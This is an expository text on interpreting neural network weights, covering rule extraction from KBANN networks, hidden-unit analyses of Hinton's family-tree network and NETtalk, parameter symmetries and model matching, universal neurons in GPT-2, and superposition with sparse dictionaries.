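A network whose initial outputs are close to 0 or 1 is hard to correct with the squared error E. The slope of E for an output unit is (y − d) × y(1 − y), so an output of 0.88 that should be 0 has a slope of only 0.09. Towell and Shavlik used a version of cross-entropy for yes-or-no outputs, whose slope is y − d, or 0.88 in this case.

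They tested KBANN on two problems about DNA, a chain of four kinds of nucleotide, written A, C, G and T. The first problem was to recognise promoters, short sequences where a protein attaches to begin reading a gene. They used 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 nucleotides long. The network had 228 inputs, one for each of the four nucleotides at each position. The second problem was to find splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts out unneeded DNA when making a protein. For this they used 1,000 sequences, each 60 nucleotides long.

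The rules came from the biological literature and performed poorly on their own. The promoter rules required exact matches to typical sequences, so they rejected all 106 examples and were correct on half. No nucleotide in those sequences occurs in every promoter. If three nucleotides each occur in about 85 percent of promoters and vary independently, all three will be present in only 61 percent.

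### Why listing every rule is expensive

Once the network is trained, we can try to rewrite each unit as a set of if-then rules. Suppose every unit feeding into it is either fully on or fully off. A set of positive links is then enough to turn the unit on if the sum of their weights and the weights of all the negative links exceeds the threshold. We could test every set of positive links and write down the smallest ones that pass.

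Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, call this approach SUBSET. The computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of links, because each link can be in a set or out of it. This means n links form 2ⁿ sets, so twenty links form about a million.

A faster search would not always help, because the list of rules can be too long. Suppose a unit turns on when at least 10 of its 20 inputs are on. Every choice of 10 inputs is a separate rule, and there are 184,756 of them. Saito and Nakano had earlier allowed at most four conditions per rule and still extracted more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 outputs. Towell and Shavlik's version of SUBSET stopped at about 300 rules for each DNA problem, which reduced accuracy somewhat.

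### Grouping weights into M-of-N rules

Towell and Shavlik noticed that many of SUBSET's rules were variations on a single condition. "At least 10 of these 20" is short enough to read, although it stands for 184,756 ordinary rules. They therefore designed a method, MofN, that looks for conditions of this form directly. It treats links with similar weights as interchangeable and has six steps:

1. Group the links into each unit by weight, merging the closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other.
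2. Replace every weight with the average of its group.
3. Delete groups that can never change whether the unit turns on, or that no training example needs.
4. Hold the weights fixed and retrain the thresholds, using a steeper S-shaped curve so that units are almost fully on or off.
5. Write each unit as a rule that adds up the remaining weights and compares the total with the threshold.
6. Replace the weights with plain "M of N" conditions wherever five rules or fewer will do.

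*Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, by Towell and Shavlik, gives the example of a unit Z with seven inputs and a threshold of 10.9. The weights from A, C and F are close to 6, and those from B, D, E and G are close to 1. Grouping similar weights and averaging each group gives 6.1 and 1.1.

If only one of the strong inputs is on, Z receives at most 6.1 + 4 × 1.1 = 10.5, which is below the threshold. If two are on, Z receives at least 12.2, which is above it. The four weak inputs therefore never affect whether Z reaches the threshold, and MofN deletes them. The resulting rule is "Z if 2 of {A, C, F}". SUBSET would need three rules to express the same condition, one for each pair.

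A unit can keep more than one group of weights. For example, Towell and Shavlik take a rule with a threshold of 10, four inputs with a weight of 5.1 and three with a weight of 3.5. MofN turns it into three conditions, any of which is sufficient: two of the strong inputs, one strong input and two weak ones, or all three weak ones.

MofN saves time by handling groups of links instead of every combination of links. Towell and Shavlik estimate that its running time grows roughly as the cube of the number of links into each unit.

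### Accuracy and faithfulness are different

The extracted rules did well on DNA not used in training. On promoters, their accuracy did not differ statistically significantly from that of the trained networks. The rules were also significantly more accurate than those from SUBSET and from three methods that produce rules without a neural network. On splice junctions, they did slightly better than the trained networks, but again the difference was not significant.

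Towell and Shavlik separately measured how often the rules and the network gave the same answer on the training examples:

| Measure (percent) | Promoters | Splice junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Original rules, correct answers | 50 | 61 |
| MofN rules, agreement with network | 99 | 93 |
| SUBSET rules, agreement with network | 87 | 86 |
| MofN rules, agreement when the network was wrong | 10 | 31 |

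The last row matters if we want to know what the networks compute. The networks rarely made mistakes on these examples, so the low figures in that row barely affect the overall agreement. But when a network did make a mistake, the MofN rules usually gave a different answer, so we could not have used them to explain the mistake.

The rules that MofN extracts can be more accurate than the network on new DNA. Towell and Shavlik's explanation is that training also fits accidental patterns in the examples and stores them in many weak links, most of which MofN deletes. This helps someone who wants good rules about promoters, but it also means that the rules' high accuracy doesn't prove that they describe the network faithfully. MofN's first four steps average weights, delete links and retrain thresholds, so the rules exactly describe an altered network, not the original.

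The rules were much easier to read than the promoter network's 3,000 links. MofN described the network in about nine rules, compared with 322 for SUBSET. One of the nine requires two of three particular nucleotides and forbids certain others, so a T at one position counts in favor of a promoter while a C or G there rules it out. But several rules could not be simplified, so they kept their numerical weights, and Towell and Shavlik call the set "somewhat murky".

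Training also relaxed the original rules' exact matches into partial ones and dropped a group of rules about the twist of the DNA molecule. A method that edits the rules directly, without a network, dropped the same group. This suggests that the twist rules contributed little in these data and that their removal was not an artifact of using a network.

### When the units keep their names

MofN labels the rules it extracts on the assumption that training has not changed what each hidden unit stands for. Towell and Shavlik looked at their trained networks and found that the meanings were usually quite stable, but they give no measurement of this. They also printed rules from only one promoter network, so it is unclear how much the rules would vary between networks.

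A unit is most likely to lose its meaning when the original rules lack a concept that the task needs. Training then changes an existing unit to cover the missing concept, and the unit's old name becomes misleading. Adding spare hidden units lets the network represent new concepts separately, but those units have no names. In *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991) extracted rules for newly constructed features as well as for the original ones. These rules describe when a new unit turns on, but a person still has to name it.

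Another option is to make it costly for the weights to move. Towell and Shavlik describe adding this penalty to the error:

λ Σ (w − w₀)² / (1 + (w − w₀)²)

Here w₀ is a weight's value before training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is 0.5λ for a change of 1 and 0.94λ for a change of 4. Because it levels off, training can change a few links greatly while leaving most close to their original values. The paper reports that the penalty makes trained networks easier to interpret, though its experiments did not use it.

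DNA is a poor test of whether the extracted rules are right, because nobody knows the complete rules for promoters. Towell and Shavlik therefore used two of the MONKS problems, a set of artificial tasks whose correct rules are known. The first is to classify imaginary figures by whether the head and body have the same shape or the jacket is red. They damaged the correct rules in various ways, built networks from the damaged versions and checked whether training and extraction would repair them. MofN recovered the original rules for four of the five kinds of damage. For the fifth, it added a few useless conditions.

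On the second problem, which requires exactly two of six conditions to hold, a bad starting point could hinder learning. With 7 of the 15 damaged versions, the network could not learn even its training examples. Swapping a single correct condition for an irrelevant one was enough to cause this. When the network did learn and MofN could express what it had learned, the extracted rules were correct. An ordinary network with random starting weights reliably learned the same problem from 47 percent of the possible examples.

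KBANN shows that links can stay readable after backpropagation under favorable conditions. The network starts with roughly correct named rules that cover the concepts it needs, and its units end up close to fully on or off. The task should also suit M-of-N conditions, as promoter recognition does, because a protein can attach to DNA when enough of the possible bonds form. Towell and Shavlik state that networks with random starting weights violate the method's assumptions.

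*Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) applies M-of-N rules to the harder case of image networks with no written rules behind them. It distinguishes decompositional methods, which build rules from a network's parameters as MofN does, from pedagogical methods, which use only the network's behavior. A pedagogical method avoids the search through sets of links, but its rules give no information about individual weights. The paper measures the accuracy and complexity of the rules for each layer. Short, accurate rules were often available for the final layer, where the outputs have names, but the rules for the inner layers were often too inaccurate or too complex to be useful.

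## What backpropagation puts into hidden units, and why retraining changes it

KBANN's hidden units had names before training began. Most networks instead start from small random weights, so any meaning their hidden units have comes from training. In a small network, a person can sometimes read that meaning directly from the weights.

### A family tree in six hidden units

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a network on two family trees, one English and one Italian. Each tree has 12 people in three generations, and the trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. Twelve relationships, such as father, aunt and nephew, give 104 facts about who is related to whom. Given a person and a relationship, the network has to turn on the output unit for each matching relative.

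Each person and each relationship has its own input unit, so the input encodes no similarity between people. The 24 person units feed six hidden units, and the 12 relationship units feed another six. Two more hidden layers, of 12 and 6 units, lead to the 24 outputs. The network has 576 weights, not counting biases. Six units are too few for each person to have a separate one, so the network has to represent each person as a pattern of activity across the six.

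Each weight into those six units comes from an input unit that stands for one named person, so Hinton could draw the 24 weights for each of the six and look for regularities. Unit 1 mainly separates English people from Italians, unit 2 represents generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and unit 6 represents the branch of the family. None of these properties appears in the facts. Most of the other units do not encode nationality, so an English person and the Italian counterpart produce similar patterns, and what the network learns about one carries over to the other.

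None of the six units represents sex. Hinton explains that each relationship already determines the sex of the answer, since an aunt is always a woman, so encoding the first person's sex would not improve the network's predictions. One of the six relationship units serves only to predict the sex of the answer. The hidden units therefore represent what helps to reduce the error, which may not include a property that a person would have listed first.

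Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts and tested it on the other four. He did this twice, starting from different random weights, and the network got all four right the first time and three the second. The test was tiny but difficult, because in training the network had seen the person in each question only with other answers, so direct correlations between people and answers would favor the wrong ones. In every test the network also slightly activated the correct relative's counterpart in the other family, as we would expect if the two families share most of their hidden units.

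Rumelhart and colleagues kept shrinking this network's weights during training to make them easier to read. Hinton notes that, as a side effect, two units sometimes develop similar weights and together perform a function that one could perform alone. This happens because shrinking is equivalent to adding a penalty on the squares of the weights, and two weights of 0.5w incur half the penalty of one weight of w: (0.5w)² + (0.5w)² = 0.5w².

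The short descriptions of the hidden units fit the weights Hinton shows, and the network's success on new facts supports them. But he shows only the weights from named inputs, not those in the deeper layers, and he doesn't report whether units for nationality and generation appeared again in the second run.

### NETtalk and its three sets of weights

Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg did compare the results of several runs, on a much larger network called NETtalk. *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (1987) describes how NETtalk converts spelling into speech sounds. The network takes in seven letters at a time and produces the sound of the middle one. Each of the seven positions has 29 input units, one for each letter and three for punctuation and word boundaries, for a total of 203. These feed 80 hidden units, which feed 26 outputs. Most outputs represent ways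 of making a sound, such as whether it is voiced or nasal, and the rest represent stress and syllable boundaries.

The network has 203 × 80 = 16,240 weights into the hidden units and 80 × 26 = 2,080 out of them. With a threshold for each of the 309 units, it has 18,629 parameters in total.

After training, the network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg analysed got 95 percent of the sounds right in 1,000 common words. A network with no hidden units never got above 82 percent. A larger network, with 120 hidden units, reached 98 percent on the same words and 77 percent on a dictionary of 20,012 words before any further training, so it had done more than memorize the words it was trained on.

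On average, about 20 percent of the hidden units were highly active for any one input, and most of the others were nearly inactive. The network therefore represented each input with a group of units, rather than with a single unit or all of them. A few hidden units had clear roles, including one that responded only to vowels. Most were involved in more than one regularity, so no single name would fit them.

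Sejnowski and Rosenberg tested how precise the weights had to be by adding a random number between −0.5 and 0.5 to every weight in a trained network. This changed each weight by 0.25 on average and had little effect on performance. The weights had an average size of 0.8, and almost all lay between −2 and 2. Sixteen values spaced 0.25 apart cover that range, so each weight needs only about 4 bits. At that precision the network takes up about 80,000 bits, compared with nearly 2,000,000 for the dictionary.

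We can therefore ignore most of the digits in each weight, much as Hopfield could replace weights with their signs. But we can't conclude that any particular weight is unimportant, because random changes to thousands of weights partly cancel out, and a deliberate change to a few might do more harm.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg then looked for structure in the hidden units' activity. For each of 79 English letter-sound pairs, such as "c" pronounced as in "cat", they averaged the activation of each of the 80 hidden units. They then built a tree by repeatedly merging the pairs with the most similar averages. Vowels and consonants separated completely. Within the vowels, the next division was mostly by letter, while the consonants grouped more by sound.

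They repeated this for three networks that started from different random weights. The learned weights were "completely different", but the trees were the same apart from some details. They also could not find units in different networks that had the same function. They concluded that we should look for a network's stable properties in groups of units, not in single units or connections.

The matching trees are weaker evidence than they seem. Bullinaria, in *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, built a similar network with 300 hidden units that pronounced all 2,998 of its training words correctly. When he grouped its hidden-unit activity the same way, "give" appeared beside "gibe" and "pint" beside "tint", pairs that are spelled similarly but have different vowel sounds. The network had learned these exceptions, but the tree didn't show them. Distances between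 activity patterns count all hidden units equally, whereas the output weights make some matter much more than others.

Some of the agreement also comes from the task. *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, a follow-up analysis, found that the hidden units organise vowels by how high and how far forward the tongue is, even when the outputs don't encode this. But much of that organisation was already present in the simple correspondences between English vowels and their spellings, so any network that learns to pronounce English would probably pick it up.

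### Different weights, same function

Networks with "completely different" weights can still perform the same computation, because some changes to the weights, called symmetries, leave the output the same for every input. Sejnowski and Rosenberg don't report undoing these changes before comparing their networks, so we can't tell how much of the difference in weights reflected a difference in computation.

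The simplest symmetry is reordering. Suppose a hidden layer computes y = f(Wx + b), where x lists the inputs, W holds the incoming weights and b the biases, and the next layer receives Vy. If P is a matrix that reorders the units, we can replace

W with PW,  b with Pb,  and V with VPᵀ

The function f acts on each unit separately, so the hidden activations are the same numbers in a new order, and Pᵀ restores the old order before the next layer uses them. NETtalk's 80 hidden units have 80! possible orders, or about 7 × 10¹¹⁸. Training starts from random weights and favors no order over another, so hidden unit 12 in one run has no particular relation to hidden unit 12 in the next.

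We can also flip the sign of a hidden unit. NETtalk's S-shaped curve satisfies f(−x) = 1 − f(x), so reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weights and bias changes its activation from y to 1 − y. If its outgoing weight was v, it contributed vy to the next unit's input, which equals v − v(1 − y). To keep that contribution the same, we change the outgoing weight to −v and add v to the next unit's bias. The two hall-light networks were related in this way. Each of the 80 units can be flipped or not, which multiplies the number of equivalent networks by 2⁸⁰, to about 9 × 10¹⁴².

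NETtalk's weights can also change without affecting its output, because exactly one input unit is on at each of the seven letter positions. We can add 3 to all 29 weights from one position into a hidden unit and subtract 3 from that unit's bias, and the output will stay the same for any real text. A positive weight from "c" might therefore mean only that the bias is low. To interpret it, we have to compare it with the weights from the other letters at the same position.

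ReLU units can't be flipped in this way, but they can be rescaled. Multiplying a ReLU unit's total by a positive number c also multiplies its activation by c, so we can multiply its incoming weights and bias by c and divide its outgoing weights by c without changing what it contributes to the network. For example, an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 2 can become 6 and 1, because the product is still 6. A penalty on squared weights removes this freedom because it is smallest when both weights equal √6, or about 2.4.

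### What changes in a transformer

Transformers allow more mixing than this. In an attention head, the score between a position with vector x and one with vector y is the dot product of a query, W_Q x, and a key, W_K y, which we can write as

xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K y

For any invertible matrix A, we can replace W_Q with A W_Q and W_K with (Aᵀ)⁻¹ W_K without changing the attention scores, because Aᵀ(Aᵀ)⁻¹ cancels. If queries and keys have 64 entries each, A contains 4,096 numbers that we can vary almost freely. Only the product W_Qᵀ W_K is fixed, so a single weight in W_Q has no fixed value to interpret. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, describes a similar freedom between the value and output matrices. We can also reorder the heads in a layer without changing its output.

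Many recent language models use rotary position encoding, which greatly restricts the freedom between queries and keys. The model divides the 64 entries into 32 pairs and rotates each pair through an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. The score then depends on the distance between the two tokens:

xᵀ W_Qᵀ R(s − t) W_K y

Here R is the rotation, and t and s are the positions of the query and the key. The matrix A now has to cancel at every distance. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) derives that we can still rotate and scale each pair separately, but we can't mix pairs. That leaves 64 free numbers instead of 4,096. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which uses symmetries to find versions of a model that are easier to compress, reaches the same restriction for rotations. It doesn't change the query and key matrices because so little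 freedom remains, but rotary encoding doesn't affect the values and outputs.

This makes rotary models slightly easier to read. Each pair of rows in the query weights can be identified by its speed of rotation, although the two rows within a pair are still interchangeable with rotated versions of themselves.

The residual stream has no fixed coordinates either. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) explains how to rotate it. Before each layer, a transformer normalises the size of the stream's vector, usually with learned scaling factors. We can move those factors into the next weight matrix without changing the function. We can then rotate the whole stream, as long as every matrix that writes to it applies the rotation and every matrix that reads from it undoes it. An individual entry of the stream, such as entry 300,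 therefore has no particular meaning.

The hidden units of an MLP layer are different because f acts on each one separately, so we generally can't mix two of them and then undo the mixing. We can reorder them, and in some designs rescale them. So if any single part of a transformer keeps its meaning after retraining, it is more likely to be an MLP unit than an entry of the stream or of a query.

### What uniqueness theorems guarantee

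Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that reordering and sign flips are the only symmetries of networks with one hidden layer of S-shaped units and no redundant units. A unit is redundant if, for example, it has no effect on the output or duplicates another unit. If two such networks give the same output for every input, reordering and sign flips are enough to turn one network's weights into the other's.

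Later theorems extend this to some ReLU networks, with scaling in place of sign flips. They need stronger conditions because the weights of a ReLU network can sometimes change in other ways without affecting its output. For example, a unit whose total is never positive contributes nothing, so small changes to its weights have no effect. If two units are on for every input, they pass on their totals unchanged, so we can mix their incoming weights and reverse the mixing in their outgoing weights, as long as both units stay on.

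These theorems show that two networks with radically different weights can't compute exactly the same function. But they apply only when the networks agree on every possible list of input numbers. NETtalk receives only zeros and ones, so the theorems don't rule out the extra freedom in its letter weights.

The theorems also don't apply when two functions are only approximately equal. If two hidden units have nearly the same activation, outgoing weights of 1 and 1 have almost the same effect as 2 and 0. More importantly, retraining with backpropagation isn't guaranteed to produce the same function. The two horse networks had no hidden units to reorder, yet they gave different outputs for the pig. A Boltzmann machine without hidden units avoids this problem because it has a single best set of weights. Retrained networks can even use different algorithms to do the same arithmetic.

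### Matching two trained networks

We can find out how much of the difference between two runs is real by undoing the symmetries as well as possible and seeing what remains. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) do this for reordering by searching for the order of network B's hidden units that brings its weights closest to network A's.

Suppose two networks, A and B, each have a layer of two units. The units' incoming weights are (2, 0) and (0, 1) in A, and (0.1, 1.1) and (1.9, 0) in B. Multiplying corresponding weights and adding the products gives 0.2 in the original order and 4.9 if we swap B's units, so the swapped order is the better match. If we average the two networks without swapping, we get (1.05, 0.55) and (0.95, 0.5), which are nearly identical. If we swap first, we get (1.95, 0) and (0.05, 1.05), which remain distinct and close to A's original units.

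In a deep network, reordering the units in one layer also changes the weights into the next, so all the layers have to be matched together. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best overall match is computationally intractable in general. Their method finds the best order for one layer while holding the others fixed, then moves to another layer, and repeats this until the orders stop changing. This usually takes seconds to a few minutes and needs no data.

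They test the match by moving in a straight line from one set of weights to the other:

(1 − λ)Θ_A + λΘ_B

Here Θ_A and Θ_B are all the weights of the two networks, with B reordered to match A, and λ goes from 0 to 1. The barrier is the highest error along the line minus the average of the errors at its ends. Without matching, the networks in the middle of the line usually perform badly. If the barrier is zero, we can average the two networks' weights without increasing the error.

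Matching removed the barrier for networks trained on MNIST digits and for wide versions of ResNet-20, an image classifier, trained on small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. On ImageNet, a larger and harder collection, it lowered the barrier by 67 percent. Networks of ordinary width did not match well. Ainsworth and colleagues point out that a good order may not exist, or their method may have failed to find one, since even a network with three layers of 512 units has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ possible orders. They also constructed weights, though not by ordinary training, for which no reordering works.

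In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) confirm that the barrier remains large for ResNet-20 at one or two times its normal width. The zero barriers in *Git Re-Basin* needed networks 16 to 32 times as wide as these. Such wide networks have many spare units, which may make a matching unit easier to find and a poor match less harmful, so we should be careful about applying the zero-barrier result to narrower networks.

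The main finding of *BUMP* is that matched networks still differ. Kiss and colleagues trained 100 networks at each of several widths, paired and matched them, and mixed a little of one network's weights into the other's. At 16 times the normal width, networks with 10 percent of their partner's weights mixed in were on average 0.18 percentage points more accurate on new images than the originals. Without matching, the same mixture was 0.07 points less accurate than the original. Moving the weights the same distance in a random direction made almost no difference to accuracy. If matching had made the two sets of weights identical, mixing them would have changed nothing. The small gain suggests that each network had learned something useful that the other had not.

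For transformers, reordering is not enough. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) used a wider range of symmetries and found the first paths with low or zero barriers between independently trained GPT-2 models, and between image transformers. Li and Shen extended this to larger models. They first find the best rotation of the residual stream. Then they match attention heads by comparing the products of their matrices, which don't depend on A, and match the MLP units. Finally, they use gradient descent to adjust the rotations and other continuous changes in both models, so that the networks on the line between them have low error.

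Li and Shen report a barrier close to zero for language models with 160 million parameters and small barriers for models with billions. The barrier is low partly because they choose the symmetries to make the mixture perform well. But the symmetries don't alter what either model computes, so the result still shows that much of the apparent distance between the models came from differences that don't affect their outputs.

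Some differences between trained models affect how they generalise. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) notes that low barriers between models are less reliable outside image recognition, and cites work by Juneja and colleagues on language models that had no low-barrier path between them. Those models relied on different properties of the text, so a description of one model's weights would have given wrong predictions about the other.

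### Neurons that recur

A low barrier shows that two networks average well, but not whether a particular unit in one has a counterpart in the other. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) checked this unit by unit across five GPT2-medium models with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Each model's MLP layers contain 98,304 hidden units, often called neurons.

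For each neuron in the first model, they computed its activation's correlation with that of every neuron in the other four models over 100 million tokens, and kept the highest from each model. With so many candidates, some would correlate fairly well by chance, so they also computed the highest correlation with random mixtures of a layer's neurons. They subtracted this baseline and called a neuron universal if the average difference was above 0.5.

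Only 1,253 neurons passed, or about 1.3 percent. The share was similar in Pythia-160M, another language model, and about 4.2 percent in the smaller GPT2-small. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.5 threshold is arbitrary. The models compared differed only in their random seed, so we would expect fewer matches between models with different designs or data.

The neurons that recur are mostly easy to describe. Many respond to a single word or part of a word. Others respond to a letter of the alphabet, and 18 of the 26 letters have at least one. Still others respond to a comma in the previous token, position in the text, negation or medical writing. Recurring neurons tend to have large weights and a strongly negative bias, so they stay off most of the time and occasionally become very active. A neuron that had a good match in one model usually had one in all the others, often at a similar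 depth.

A neuron that recurs across models doesn't have the same weights in each, however. Such neurons are matched by their activations, and their input weights multiply a residual stream whose coordinates may differ between models. To compare the weights, we would first have to align the two models' streams, as Li and Shen do.

Gurnee and colleagues used a neuron's outgoing weights to predict what it does. The neuron, in the last layer of GPT2-medium, had some of the largest weights in the model but hardly any direct effect on the score of any token. They suspected that it worked by making the residual stream's vector larger, so that the final normalisation scaled everything else down. When they fixed the neuron at higher values, the order of the predicted tokens barely changed, but the probabilities became more evenly spread, as expected. They found a similar neuron in GPT2-small. In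 some cases, though, raising the activation made the model more certain, so the description is incomplete.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked universal neurons, the few that recur across models, through training, again in five models. They appeared early and became more common, especially in the deeper layers, and over 80 percent of those found at one stage were still universal at the next. They matter to the models' predictions, since ablating them significantly increased both the models' error and the KL divergence from their original output, especially in the first layer.

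Whole models may have low barriers between them despite sharing few universal neurons because averaging requires only that matched neurons be compatible enough for the mixture to predict well. A correlation too weak for Gurnee and colleagues' threshold might be sufficient. Two models could also represent the same property with different combinations of neurons, so that no single neuron matches. The activations of the neurons that don't recur fit this second possibility, because their totals usually follow a bell curve, the shape produced by adding up many small, unrelated contributions.

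## Why one weight serves many features in a dense network

Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units, could explain why so few of the GPT-2 neurons recurred. Features that share units have to share weights too. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built a network small enough to show how this sharing works.

### Five features in two dimensions

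The network takes a list of n feature values, x, compresses it into m hidden values, h, and tries to recover the original list:

h = Wx  and then  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here W is a table of weights with m rows and n columns, Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged, and b holds one bias per feature. Combining the two steps gives x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i in the space of hidden units. The entry of WᵀW for two features is the dot product of their directions, or their overlap. Ideally, every feature would have an overlap of 1 with itself and 0 with the others. But m dimensions can contain at most m directions at right angles to one another, so if a network stores more than m features, some different features must overlap.

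Elhage and colleagues set each feature to zero with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise to a random number between 0 and 1. They also made some features more important by making errors in them count more in the loss. With five features and two hidden units, the network stored only the two most important features, at right angles, when the features were never zero. At 80 percent sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

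A regular pentagon has these ten weights:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Hidden unit 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.59 | −0.59 | −0.95 |

Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31. Directions that aren't neighbours are 144 degrees apart and overlap by −0.81.

Suppose only feature 1 is on, with a value of 1. The totals for the five outputs are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. A bias of −0.31 on each output cancels the small positive totals, and the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The network returns 0.69 for feature 1 and zero for the others, so the right feature is on but its value is too low. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes this shrinkage as a drawback of suppressing interference.

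If features 1 and 3 are both on, the result is much worse. Each receives 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which the bias pushes below zero, so the network misses both. Feature 2, which is absent but lies between them, receives 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62, and the network returns 0.31 for it. At 90 percent sparsity, two or more of the five features are on in only 8 percent of inputs, compared with 81 percent at 50 percent sparsity.

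The ReLU is what makes the pentagon better than storing only two features. Suppose five equally important features are set to 1, one at a time, and we add up the squared errors. Storing two features perfectly and ignoring the other three gives an error of 3. The pentagon without a ReLU or bias gives 5 × (2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²) = 7.5. With the ReLU and the bias, the only error left is the shortfall of 0.31 on each feature, and the total falls to 0.48. Elhage and colleagues show that without the ReLU, storing more features than dimensions never lowers the error.

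### What a single weight contributes

Feature 1 strongly raises the activation of hidden unit 1, features 2 and 5 raise it a little, and features 3 and 4 lower it. Researchers call a unit that responds to several features polysemantic.

To find how one feature affects another, we have to add up the routes through all the hidden units. The effective connection between features i and j is

Uᵢⱼ = Σₖ Wₖᵢ Wₖⱼ

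where k runs over the hidden units. Each weight appears in the sums that connect its feature with all five. Suppose we delete the −0.81 between feature 3 and hidden unit 1. The unwanted connection between features 1 and 3 disappears, as we might hope. But feature 3's connection with itself falls from 1 to 0.35, and its connection with feature 2 rises from 0.31 to 0.56. The ten weights have to produce fifteen effective connections, counting each feature's connection with itself, so the network can't set each one separately.

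Rotating the pentagon changes the individual weights but none of the fifteen effective connections, so it makes sense to read U instead of W to learn what this network does.

The same reasoning applies between layers of a larger network. Suppose a feature in one layer has direction d, the next layer detects a feature along direction e, and the weight matrix M lies between them. The effective connection is

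eᵀMd = Σᵢ Σⱼ eᵢ Mᵢⱼ dⱼ

If M has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, this sum has up to a million terms. With 10,000 features on each side, each weight contributes a term to up to 100 million such sums. A short description can fit the weight only if nearly all of its terms are negligible or happen to have something in common. This seems to be rare. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) found descriptions that held up on new text for under 2 percent of the weights they sampled from two dense language models.

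### Other reasons for neurons with several roles

Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results carry over to real networks. The main evidence that they do is that polysemantic neurons are common, especially in language models. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on reading networks, calls superposition a hypothesis for large language models, because polysemantic neurons can have other causes.

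One possible cause is chance. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) describes a trained network whose neurons were polysemantic even though it had fewer features than neurons. It suggests, but does not prove, that training is more likely to end at an overlapping solution because there are far more ways to encode features with overlapping groups of neurons than with separate ones. If so, having more features than neurons would be sufficient for shared weights but not necessary.

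Some neurons may also look polysemantic only because they detect a word with several meanings. A neuron that responds to "bank" as both a lender and a riverside, for example, may just be detecting the word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) compared pairs that share a word but not a meaning with pairs that share a meaning but not a word. The shared word consistently produced more overlap, in models from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. Standard measures of superposition therefore include some overlap that does not come from representing unrelated concepts together.

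### Sparse dictionaries and transcoders

If features are directions, we can try to find them by looking at many activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network trained for this purpose. It takes a layer's activation vector a and computes

f = ReLU(Ea + c)  and then  â = Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Here E and c are learned weights and biases, and the directions dᵢ form a dictionary, usually with many more entries than a has dimensions. Training makes â close to a while penalising large values of f, so only a few entries are active at a time. Researchers then name each entry by looking at the inputs that activate it.

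A transcoder has the same form, but it takes the input to an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output. We can use it in place of the layer to trace connections from one named feature to another. As *Circuit Insights* (2025) explains, part of each feature's effect on later features depends only on the transcoder's weights, so we can study that part without running the model on any text.

Dictionary learning methods can find interpretable features even in a model that doesn't use superposition, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, so a readable dictionary doesn't prove that the model uses it. Some features also mix different senses of a word. Ait Hou and Hwa found this in 18 to 36 percent of sparse autoencoder features.

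Dictionaries may also improve on ordinary neurons less than researchers expected. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects, and small sets of neurons handled steps such as getting from a city to its state. This seriously challenges the idea that neurons are the wrong units to study. But a small circuit for one task doesn't show that its neurons have only one role, because a neuron that matters for verb agreement can also do something unrelated on other text.

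*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that, in a case where the model's next word was "red", the output directions of two transcoder features could be rebuilt from just four neurons each. The paper treats this as evidence that some features are clear concepts formed from a few polysemantic neurons. If that is typical, neurons are still shared among features, but much less than in the worst case, where every neuron serves every feature.

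### Interference weights

Finding the right features would still not make the connections between them readable. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain why in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, using the same toy model. Its task is to return each feature unchanged, so in an ideal network every feature would connect only to itself. The pentagon's overlaps of 0.31 and −0.81 are interference weights, which are effective connections that serve no purpose in the task and exist because the features are crowded together.

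We know all five features exactly, but they still interfere because every signal passes through two hidden units. Similarly, a dictionary for a real model lets us name the features at both ends of a connection, but the model's weights still pass the signal through a space with fewer dimensions than features.

The pentagon's connections do not mean that the network learned to treat feature 1 as evidence for feature 2 and against feature 3. Half of the pairs in a pentagon are neighbours, so if the features are equally important and independent, the connection between features 1 and 2 is as likely to be −0.81 as 0.31 after retraining.

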